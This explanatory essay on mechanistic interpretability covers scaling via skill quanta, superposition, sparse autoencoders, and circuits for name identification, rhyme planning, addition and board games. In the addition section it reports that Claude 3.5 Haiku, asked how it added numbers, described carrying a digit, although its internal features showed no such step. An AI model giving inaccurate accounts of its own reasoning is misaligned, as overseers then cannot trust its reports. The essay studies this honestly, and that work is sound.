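The clearest evidence about the mechanism comes from the clamping experiments, in which each sub-circuit learned smoothly when the others were already in place. The sharp drop in loss came from the way the sub-circuits multiply one another's effects. It is fair to call the fast part of the curve a "phase transition", but the training rule doesn't change at that point. If the term implies a threshold in some external condition, such as the temperature at which ice melts, it fits the training data better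 than the training time. Aoyama and colleagues found such a threshold in how often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat. Induction heads formed above it but not below it, at least within the length of their training runs.

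## How many skills are learned and stored in one network

A language model learns many skills besides induction, including grammar, arithmetic, facts about physics and the syntax of programming languages. Training produces them all by reducing a single loss. That loss is an average over many predictions, so its gradient has one term for each prediction. A sentence with a plural subject strengthens the pathways that help to choose a plural verb, and a worked addition problem strengthens those that help with addition. How much a skill lowers the average loss depends on how often the data require it and how much it improves the prediction each time.

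### Learning in order of usefulness

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used this idea to explain scaling laws, the regular curves along which loss falls as developers increase a model's size or training data. They conjecture that knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, which they call quanta, and that a network has either learned a given unit or not. Some units reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. They also assume that the frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th most common skill is needed for a share of predictions equal to

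p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over every k, which makes the shares add up to one.

Suppose that each prediction needs exactly one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on that prediction from b to a. After n skills, the excess loss (the part above the minimum, a) comes entirely from predictions that need a skill the network has not learned. Adding up their shares gives approximately

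excess loss = (b − a) / (α·ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

The exponent is α instead of α+1 because the excess loss adds up all the skills still missing, not just the next one. With α = 0.5, the most common skill is needed for 38 per cent of predictions, the second for 14 per cent and the third for 7 per cent. Later skills matter much less individually:

| Skills learned | Share of the original excess loss that remains | Share that the next skill removes |
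|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6% | 0.038% |
| 200 | 5.4% | 0.013% |
| 400 | 3.8% | 0.005% |
| 800 | 2.7% | 0.002% |

Each time the number of skills doubles, the excess loss falls to about 71 per cent of its previous value, so halving the excess loss takes four times as many skills.

If every skill takes up the same number of weights, the number of skills grows in proportion to the size of the network, and the excess loss falls with size with the same exponent, α. The loss falls more slowly with data. If a network needs 1,000 relevant examples to learn each skill, it needs about 2.6 million training examples to learn the 100th skill and 7.4 million to learn the 200th, so twice as many skills require 2.8 times as much data. The excess loss is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −α/(α+1), which is −1/3 in this case. The same exponent applies to training steps if a skill that is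 half as common takes twice as long to learn.

### Many small jumps, one smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues tested the model by training each network on 500 small tasks. Each task was to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of 1s. Every task had its own set of three bits, and a separate set of 500 bits indicated which task applied. Task frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so some tasks were much more common than others. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 ReLU neurons.

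On each task, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss over all 500 tasks fell smoothly, close to the predicted power laws. Larger networks and networks trained on more data solved more tasks, roughly in order of frequency. The results for network size were noisier than those for data, possibly because the random initial weights affected which tasks a network learned.

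This experiment shows that many sudden improvements can add up to a smooth scaling law. But the researchers built separate skills and power-law frequencies into the data, and natural text may not have either. They also examined seven Pythia language models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion weights, not counting the weights that convert tokens to vectors and back. The average loss of the six smaller models fell as size to the power −0.083, but the largest model did not fit the curve. At that rate, doubling a model's size cuts its loss by about 6 per cent, and halving the loss would take a model about 4,200 times as large.

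The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Borrowing from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call the first kind of token monogenic (dependent on one skill) and the second polygenic (dependent on several). They acknowledge that a simpler explanation for the gradual improvements may be that learning is not divided into discrete units. Since they had only one training run for each model size, some of the sudden drops could also be noise.

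To look for skills, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly. They calculated the loss gradient for each token and grouped tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that predictions made by the same mechanism should depend on the same weights. Many of the 400 groups were coherent, such as one containing tokens that continued a numerical sequence. The theory predicted that group size would fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is only weak support, because the measurement is consistent with a wide range of predicted exponents. The method also assigns each token to a single skill, although most tokens in the larger comparison seemed to depend on several.

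### Competition between skills

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, used the Adam optimiser to train a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, whereas it would have taken about ten times as long if the two were learned independently. Its rapid progress began when the common task was almost finished. The researchers call this the Domino effect.

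Their explanation is easiest to follow for SignGD, a simplified relative of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. Suppose the common skill contributes 0.9 to the gradient on some weight and the rarer one contributes −0.1. The total is 0.8, so the weight takes a full step in the direction that improves the common skill. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's contribution is close to zero and the rarer skill determines the direction. The steps are as large as before, so the rarer skill now improves quickly. Plain gradient descent would add the contributions together, and both skills would improve from the start, the rarer one at a ninth of the speed.

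Liu and colleagues summarise the competition in a single equation. Let u be the share of a skill that the network has still to learn, and p the skill's frequency:

du₁/dt = −η · p₁u₁ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + N₀)

The same equation holds for every other skill, with its own p and u on top. The constant η sets the overall speed, and N₀ represents updates wasted on noise. If N₀ is zero and η is 1, the skills divide a fixed amount of progress among themselves. Two skills with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 then develop as follows:

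| Time | Common skill | Rarer skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 82% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 1.9 | almost 100% | 90% |

The common skill is 90 per cent complete at time 1.13 and the rarer one at 1.90. The second skill is nine times rarer but takes only 1.7 times as long to reach that point.

In the extreme case, a network learns its skills strictly one after another, and each takes the same time to learn. The excess loss then falls in proportion to the number of training steps raised to the power −α. This is faster than in the independent model, where the exponent is −α/(α+1). For α = 0.5, doubling the number of steps leaves 71 per cent of the excess loss, compared with 79 per cent in the independent model. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 parity tasks, the best settings of Adam gave exponents between the two predictions.

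Measurements on large language models do not establish whether skills are learned independently or one after another. The original analysis of Chinchilla found an exponent of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. For a model-size exponent of 0.34, the independent model predicts a data exponent of 0.25, and the one-after-another model predicts 0.34. The original data exponent was closer to the independent model's prediction, but a later reanalysis of the same results changed it to 0.37, which is closer to the one-after-another model's prediction. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their simplest model fully describes scaling.

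They also simulated a network with only ten adjustable weights for up to 100 skills, each of which improved when the weights moved in its own direction. A hundred directions in ten dimensions cannot all be at right angles, so progress on one skill helped some of the others and harmed the rest. Some skills never developed, and some ended up worse than random guessing because more common skills had moved the weights the wrong way.

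### Skills that depend on other skills

Frequency alone can't determine the order in which skills are learned if one skill depends on another. Take a parity task with six relevant bits out of 100. A network that already computes the parity of two sets of three bits only has to combine the two results. Without those results, it has to find the right six bits among 1.2 billion possible sets, compared with 161,700 possible sets of three. Finding only some of the bits doesn't improve its accuracy, because even five of the six predict the answer no better than chance. The parts of an induction circuit depend on each other in a similar way.

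Liu and colleagues found that dependence of this kind can also cause the Domino effect. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark found that when skills depended on one another, training on a broad range of tasks sometimes made a narrow skill much faster to learn, because the easier tasks served as a curriculum. Training on the target skill alone can therefore remove the steps that lead to it. They also tried to extract single skills from general networks by deleting the other parts, but often could not cleanly separate the parts a skill used from the rest.

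### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The growth laws for simple networks suggest that it should mainly strengthen existing circuits, because working pathways grow faster than new ones.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared the language model Llama-7B with several fine-tuned versions of it on entity tracking, a task in which a model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. One version had been fine-tuned on arithmetic and had become much better at entity tracking. All the models used largely the same circuit for the task. The parts of the original model's circuit, taken from a fine-tuned version and run alone, did better than the whole original model. Patching activations from one model into another showed that most of the improvement came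 from better handling of the right object's position.

Llama-7B could already track entities to some extent before fine-tuning, which makes reuse more likely. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Xu Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore studied mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning produced large gains. The circuits before and after fine-tuning contained mostly the same parts, but the connections between them changed considerably. In these cases, fine-tuning built a partly new circuit from old parts rather than only strengthening an existing mechanism.

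### More features than neurons

The quantization model assumes that each skill needs its own share of the weights. The activations also have limited capacity, and a network may have to represent more properties of its input than it has neurons. Researchers call these properties features and usually assume that the network represents each one as a direction in its activations. To read a feature, a later part of the network multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and adds up the products.

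Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, but superposition lets them hold three features at 120 degrees to one another:

feature 1 = (1, 0)

feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 1 is active, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, and the result is exactly right. Interference appears when several features are active at the same time:

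| Active features | Activations of the two neurons | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

With two active features, each reading is half what it should be, and with three, the signals cancel completely. Superposition therefore works well only if features are rarely active together. Suppose each feature is independently active in 1 per cent of inputs. Of the inputs with any active feature, 99 per cent have just one, which the network reads perfectly. If each feature is instead active in half of inputs, only 43 per cent have just one.

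The alternative is to store two features at right angles and drop the third. If the three matter equally, the triangle gives a lower average squared error in the readings as long as each feature is active less than about 46 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent, its error is about 66 times smaller.

A layer with more neurons has more room to store features with little overlap. With 1,000 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.03, so a few active features barely disturb one another. But these overlaps add up, and 100 other active features would add noise of about 0.3 to a reading that should be 0 or 1. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example of this interference with five concepts stored in two neurons, where activating "dog" and "heart" together could look like "apple".

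Superposition is one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature. In the triangle, the first neuron is polysemantic because its activation changes with all three features. But superposition and polysemanticity are distinct, as the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues. A network could store two features in two neurons along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would respond to both features, but there would be no superposition, since the network would have as many neurons as features and the features would not interfere.

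### Looking for features with sparse autoencoders

To look for features whose directions do not match single neurons, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the first network's activations. Its hidden layer has many times more units than the number of activations it reads, and it must reconstruct those activations using only a few hidden units at a time. Each hidden unit has its own output direction, which is a candidate feature. In the triangle example, a successful autoencoder would have three hidden units, one for each direction.

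Researchers often judge such features by whether a language model can describe them. The model writes an explanation based on examples that activate a feature, and the explanation is scored on how well it predicts which other text activates it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores overlapped with those for the trained version, but in the smallest models the trained version scored higher. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell to about chance.

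The features from random networks were simpler. Most responded to only one or a few tokens, and they did not become more varied in later layers. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as more abstract features would. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already sparse, because most words and concepts are rare, and that random weights largely preserve this sparsity. The features in trained networks can still be real, but a good explanation of a feature is not evidence that training produced it, so researchers need a random network for comparison.

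### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, questioned whether circuits need learned features. They used subject-verb agreement, in which a model must continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". They tested whether each candidate circuit in Llama 3.1 8B was sufficient and necessary for the task by replacing the activity of ablated parts with its average and measuring the model's preference for the right verb.

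About 200 MLP neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, counting a neuron once for each token position where it mattered. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same accuracy. Earlier comparisons had favoured the autoencoders partly because they used the MLP block's output, after the block has mixed its neurons together and compressed the result. Using the neurons' own activations, before that step, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the autoencoders' advantage disappeared when Arora and colleagues switched to a more accurate attribution method, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations for the given input.

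Using neurons also avoids a weakness of autoencoders, which never reconstruct the activations perfectly and so leave out part of what the model computes. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as the step from the city to its state, and changing the activity of these neurons changed the answer.

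The neurons in a small circuit may each have more than one meaning. Each of the 200 neurons could also serve several unrelated functions on other inputs, which the agreement test would not reveal because it uses short template sentences. Li and Subramani's comparison of six tasks also gives reason for caution, because their neuron circuits varied a great deal from one example to the next.

### Does each neuron have one job?

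Many researchers still take mixed responses for granted. For example, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes them as widespread and as a fundamental obstacle to explaining language models neuron by neuron. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, on 15 October 2026, that this view rests on misread evidence. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-wrote *Zoom In*, which introduced the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

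Cammarata proposes recursive generalisation as an alternative to superposition. During training, a neuron starts with one function and then adds related ones. His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it combined unrelated things. The process is compatible with the growth laws for simple networks, which favour pathways that already work. Under superposition, unrelated features would instead share a neuron because they seldom occur at the same time.

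He now describes the cat and car neuron as a detector of V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he clarified in a 30 October revision that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

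The essay also revisits a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. *Zoom In* had described this as the network storing the car feature for later use, but Cammarata says that no later neuron uses the combination. He attributes the confusing neurons in the last layers of InceptionV1 to its architecture and to weak tools. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret when the network has architectural improvements that later became standard, with the same size and training data. Smaller versions of the network had broader neurons, but these did not mix unrelated things. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

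For language models, he gives preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately, as two "poles":

| Description of the pole | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact figures, which depend on how strongly a neuron must respond for the response to count and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. He says a companion paper will give more detail, including results for larger models such as Kimi K3.

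In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. The models and the standards both differ. In 2023, a neuron counted as interpretable if a short explanation written by GPT-4 accounted for more than half of the variation in its activity, which was true of 5,203 out of about 307,000. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* offers a better comparison. It reports that Cammarata re-examined 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL and found that about 70 per cent had one main meaning. The model is the same and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, so the increase must come from better tools, a different standard or both.

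Neel Nanda, who led the 2023 analysis of modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The definition matters because a sufficiently general description, such as "V shapes", can fit almost any set of inputs, so finding one after looking at the examples proves little. A stronger test would be to write the description first and then check whether it predicts the neuron's response to new inputs, including those that should produce a weak response or none.

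Nanda's other objection would hold even if the 90 per cent figure were right. Hindustan Times reports the objection that knowing some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may have a different role in combination with others. For example, a neuron that detects pointed objects could contribute to something unrelated when a specific other neuron is active.

A transformer would still have superposition even if every neuron had exactly one job. Suppose a model has 32 layers, each with 16,000 MLP neurons, and a residual stream of 4,000 numbers. The MLP neurons then write to the stream in 512,000 directions, of which at most 4,000 can be at right angles to one another. Their outputs would therefore overlap in the stream, and later parts of the model would have to separate them.

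## Circuits found in language, vision and game-playing networks

Subject-verb agreement only requires choosing between two verb forms. Researchers have also traced circuits for longer computations in networks that complete sentences, add numbers, classify images and play games. These accounts vary considerably in how much of the behaviour they explain.

### Choosing between two names

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) because the recipient is the sentence's indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model does it.

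The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of cases, but its average probability was only 49 per cent, since other words can also come next.

The researchers started at the output and worked backwards with path patching, a variant of activation patching that changes what one head sends directly to one chosen destination. The replacement activity came from sentences with three unrelated names, which have no right answer. If the gap between the two names' scores shrank, the connection mattered. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes. In the order in which information passes through the model, these are:

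| Class of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The word after the first "John" | Records that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | The second "John" | Looks back to the first "John" and signals its position |
| Induction | The second "John" | Uses the previous-token record to signal the same position |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | The final "to" | Steers the name-movers away from "John" |
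| Name-mover | The final "to" | Looks back to "Mary" and raises the score of that name |
| Negative name-mover | The final "to" | Lowers the score of the name it looks at |
| Backup name-mover | The final "to" | Takes over if the name-movers are missing |

The circuit finds the repeated name, excludes it and outputs the name that remains. The three name-mover heads directed on average 59 per cent of their attention to the correct name. They copy almost any name they attend to, so their attention determines which name the circuit outputs. Path patching the four S-inhibition heads shifted the name-movers' attention towards the first "John".

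These heads mostly pass on the position of the repeated name. Altering the position information in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads reduced the score gap by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of the effect of patching. Induction heads, which normally help a model repeat earlier text, here help prevent it from repeating a name.

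Ablating all three name-movers reduced the score gap by only 5 per cent, because other heads began to copy the right name. The researchers classed the eight strongest of these as backups, although only four had closely resembled name-movers before the ablation. They suspect that GPT-2 developed this redundancy because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, but they did not test this.

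With everything outside the circuit ablated, the 26 heads kept 87 per cent of the score gap. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, so a high score on this test does not show that a circuit is complete. To test completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit contained everything relevant, this should have affected both equally. It did for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a search for the worst case found sets where the two score gaps differed by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original gap.

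The 87 per cent also applies to a narrower question than how GPT-2 completes the sentence. To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over sentences from the same template, which still contains information about the sentence's grammar. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between the names, but not how it predicts that a name comes next. The researchers also left the MLP blocks intact. The model could still do the task with any single block after the first removed, but not with all of them removed.

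The account did lead to a correct prediction that, if the model excludes repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added in the middle, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent normally. Mentioning John once more instead reduced the error rate to 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

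### Planning a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by tracing features instead of attention heads. They used a replacement model, in which a separately trained network called a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the MLP blocks. The transcoder takes each block's input and predicts the output of that block and later ones, using 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time. The researchers use the replacement model to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on a single prompt.

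The replacement is imperfect. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion article on the method in Anthropic's online research journal Transformer Circuits Thread, reports a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent for the Haiku transcoder. The graph includes the missing part as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The graph also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why a head attended to particular tokens. For these reasons the researchers treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

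One simple graph shows how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model identified the state as an intermediate step, as in the neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found for this kind of question. Replacing the features for Texas with features for California changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

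In the rhyming example, the prompt asks for a couplet and supplies the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ends in "rabbit". A model that produces one token at a time could improvise until the end of the line and only then look for a rhyme, and Lindsey and colleagues expected to find this. Instead, the important features were already active on the line break, before the second line had begun:

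1. Features on the word "it" activate features for rhymes with that sound.
2. On the line break, the rhyme features activate features for possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The "rabbit" features promote a comparison, and the model writes "like a".
4. At the end of the line, they raise the score of "rabbit".

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit". Changing the same features at any other token had no effect on the final word. The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and 70 per cent of the new lines ended with the inserted word. The earlier words in a line changed to fit its new ending, so the features influenced those words as well as the last one.

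The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks the relevant features. Overall, they estimate that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They call their published cases a biased sample.

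An outside team tested the method on a circuit that researchers already understood. When GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the next number should be above 11. Earlier work by Hanna, Liu and Variengien had identified MLP neurons that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later years. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports that a transcoder also found features for larger numbers, but that the computation was split among them differently. One of the strongest features promoted high numbers almost regardless of the starting year, including 62 after 90. Another was active only for starting years between 6 and 14. The method found relevant parts of the circuit, but those parts alone suggest a different mechanism from the one the neurons suggest.

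### Three accounts of addition

Three research teams have explained how language models add numbers without writing out any steps, and their descriptions sound incompatible. Anthropic's team found that Claude 3.5 Haiku splits the problem into an approximate path and an exact one. For 36 + 59, they work as follows:

- **Approximate path.** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
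- **Exact path.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the approximate path only has to be right to within five. The nearest one to 92 is 95. No feature carries a 1 from the units to the tens, which is what a child would do on paper. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from text written by people, separately from learning to add.

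Experiments confirmed that the paths are partly independent. Suppressing the approximate features for the two inputs disrupted the estimate of the sum but did not affect the path for the final digit. The feature for adding 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic problems. In a list of academic references, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

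Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied individual neurons in four open models. In Llama3-8B, a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLP blocks accounted for 96 per cent of performance on the four basic operations. The heads move the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the model compute the answer. About 200 neurons per block, or 1.5 per cent of the block's neurons, were enough for each operation.

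Most of these neurons each follow a simple rule. One, for example, is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it adds a little to the score of 158, and neurons that follow other rules add more. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to rules of this kind, which they call heuristics. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy on problems where it applies from about 95 to 66 per cent on average, and reduced accuracy on other problems by less. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm.

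The third account begins with how models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models place each number on a helix. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, while others go round circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add two numbers, the model combines their angles on each circle, as the small networks trained on modular addition do. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

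| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The last circle is unreliable on its own. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error would produce 94 or 96. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle that repeats every 10, so a small error there would not change the last digit.

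Most of the detailed evidence comes from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Attention heads, mainly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the final token. MLP blocks 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores, or logits, for the possible answers. To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a problem with a different first number, then overwrote the activity for that number with a nine-number helix description of the original number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21. Overwriting with the original number's full activity raised it by 8.34, and a standard nine-number summary that assumed no particular shape raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than the standard summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it may not be the only way these models represent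 numbers.

Part of the disagreement is about the level of description. Nikankin and colleagues treat a neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 as a heuristic, but it could also be detecting one angle on a circle. The companion article in Transformer Circuits Thread suggests this kind of reconciliation, reporting that several of its features behave as heuristics and that the approximate and exact paths are essentially low- and high-precision versions of the circular method. Different models can't explain the disagreement, because both of the other teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

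But the accounts conflict over how much the circles explain. Some of Anthropic's important features respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, which waves do not describe well, and Nikankin and colleagues also regard circular features as only part of a larger collection. The accounts also imply different kinds of error, because a clean rotation would work equally well for every pair of numbers, whereas a collection of rules can work well for some pairs and badly for others. GPT-J gets 19.5 per cent of its answers wrong when adding two numbers below 100, and Nikankin and colleagues found that the heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B supported the right answer slightly less on problems the model failed. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments used only problems that the model solved, so they do not explain its mistakes. The best reading of the evidence is that the circles describe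 much of the information these models use to add, while the heuristics describe how unevenly neurons use it.

### From lines to curves

Researchers first saw features build on one another in image classifiers. According to Barez and colleagues, Zeiler and Fergus had shown by 2014 that the early layers of the classifier AlexNet detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traced one such sequence through the first layers of InceptionV1. The earliest neurons detect edges in the pixels, later ones detect short lines, and the next ones detect rough curves. About ten neurons in the following layers detect smoother curves.

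A detector gets its shape from the arrangement of its weights. An arch, for example, rises on the left, is level at the top and falls on the right. Suppose a neuron looks at three places and gives a weight of 1 to the line that belongs in each, and −1 to a line that slopes the wrong way on either side:

| Shape in the image | Left | Middle | Right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
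| Level line | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Straight rising line | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Valley | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

If the neuron subtracts 1 from the sum before its ReLU, only the arch activates it. The real detectors combine many more inputs, including the rough curves, but their weights follow the same principle. InceptionV1 applies the same weights at every position in the image, so a neuron can detect its curve anywhere.

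*Curve Detectors* (2020), an earlier article by some of the same researchers, tested what the neurons respond to. When the researchers rotated a curve, one detector's activation fell as the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose. This is good evidence that the neurons respond to curves at particular orientations, but it does not show how much the classifier's accuracy depends on curves, which are only one clue to what a picture shows.

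### Othello, chess and Sokoban

Board games have exact rules, so researchers can compare a network's activations with the true state of the game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from random games of Othello. The network received only the names of the squares where players had placed discs, with no board or rules, and learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. A move can turn over many of the opponent's discs, so the list of moves does not directly show which player owns a square.

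The researchers trained probes, small separate networks, to predict the contents of each square from the transformer's activations. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent. A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the activations until the probes' output showed one disc in the other colour. The transformer's predictions then largely matched the legal moves on the altered board, even when no legal game could produce it.

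Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in 2023 that the transformer represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A black disc therefore changes category after every move, so no fixed direction corresponds to "black". Earlier linear probes, which used the colours as categories, had failed on about a fifth of the squares, and this had seemed to mean that the network stored the board in a complicated way. With the categories "mine", "theirs" and "empty", linear probes worked almost perfectly.

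A board representation is only part of a circuit, which also includes the steps that calculate the board from the moves. According to Nikankin and colleagues, later work found that an Othello transformer uses many separate heuristics to make its predictions. They point out that such heuristics could be enough for a game with 64 squares, but that no short list of them would cover all of arithmetic.

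Playing chess well often requires looking ahead, unlike predicting legal moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. Jenner and colleagues used only the network, a transformer that has a position for each of the 64 squares and outputs a move in a single pass. They selected puzzles that a weaker network failed to solve and that had one clear best line, consisting of a move, the opponent's reply and a second move.

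The researchers then made a small change to each puzzle that altered the best move, and copied the network's activity on the altered puzzle into its run on the original, one square at a time. In the middle layers, the most important square was often the destination of the player's second move, although the network only has to output the first. One attention head in layer 12 carried information from that square back to the destination of the first move, and blocking this connection harmed the network's choice far more than blocking others. A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy.

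This is strong evidence that the network uses a future move to choose its present one. It is weaker evidence of search, which involves comparing several lines of play, because each puzzle had only one good line. Diogo Cruz extended the analysis in 2025 and reported that the same network used information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered alternative lines. The behaviour varied greatly between positions. Neither study measured what share of Leela's move choices depends on looking ahead.

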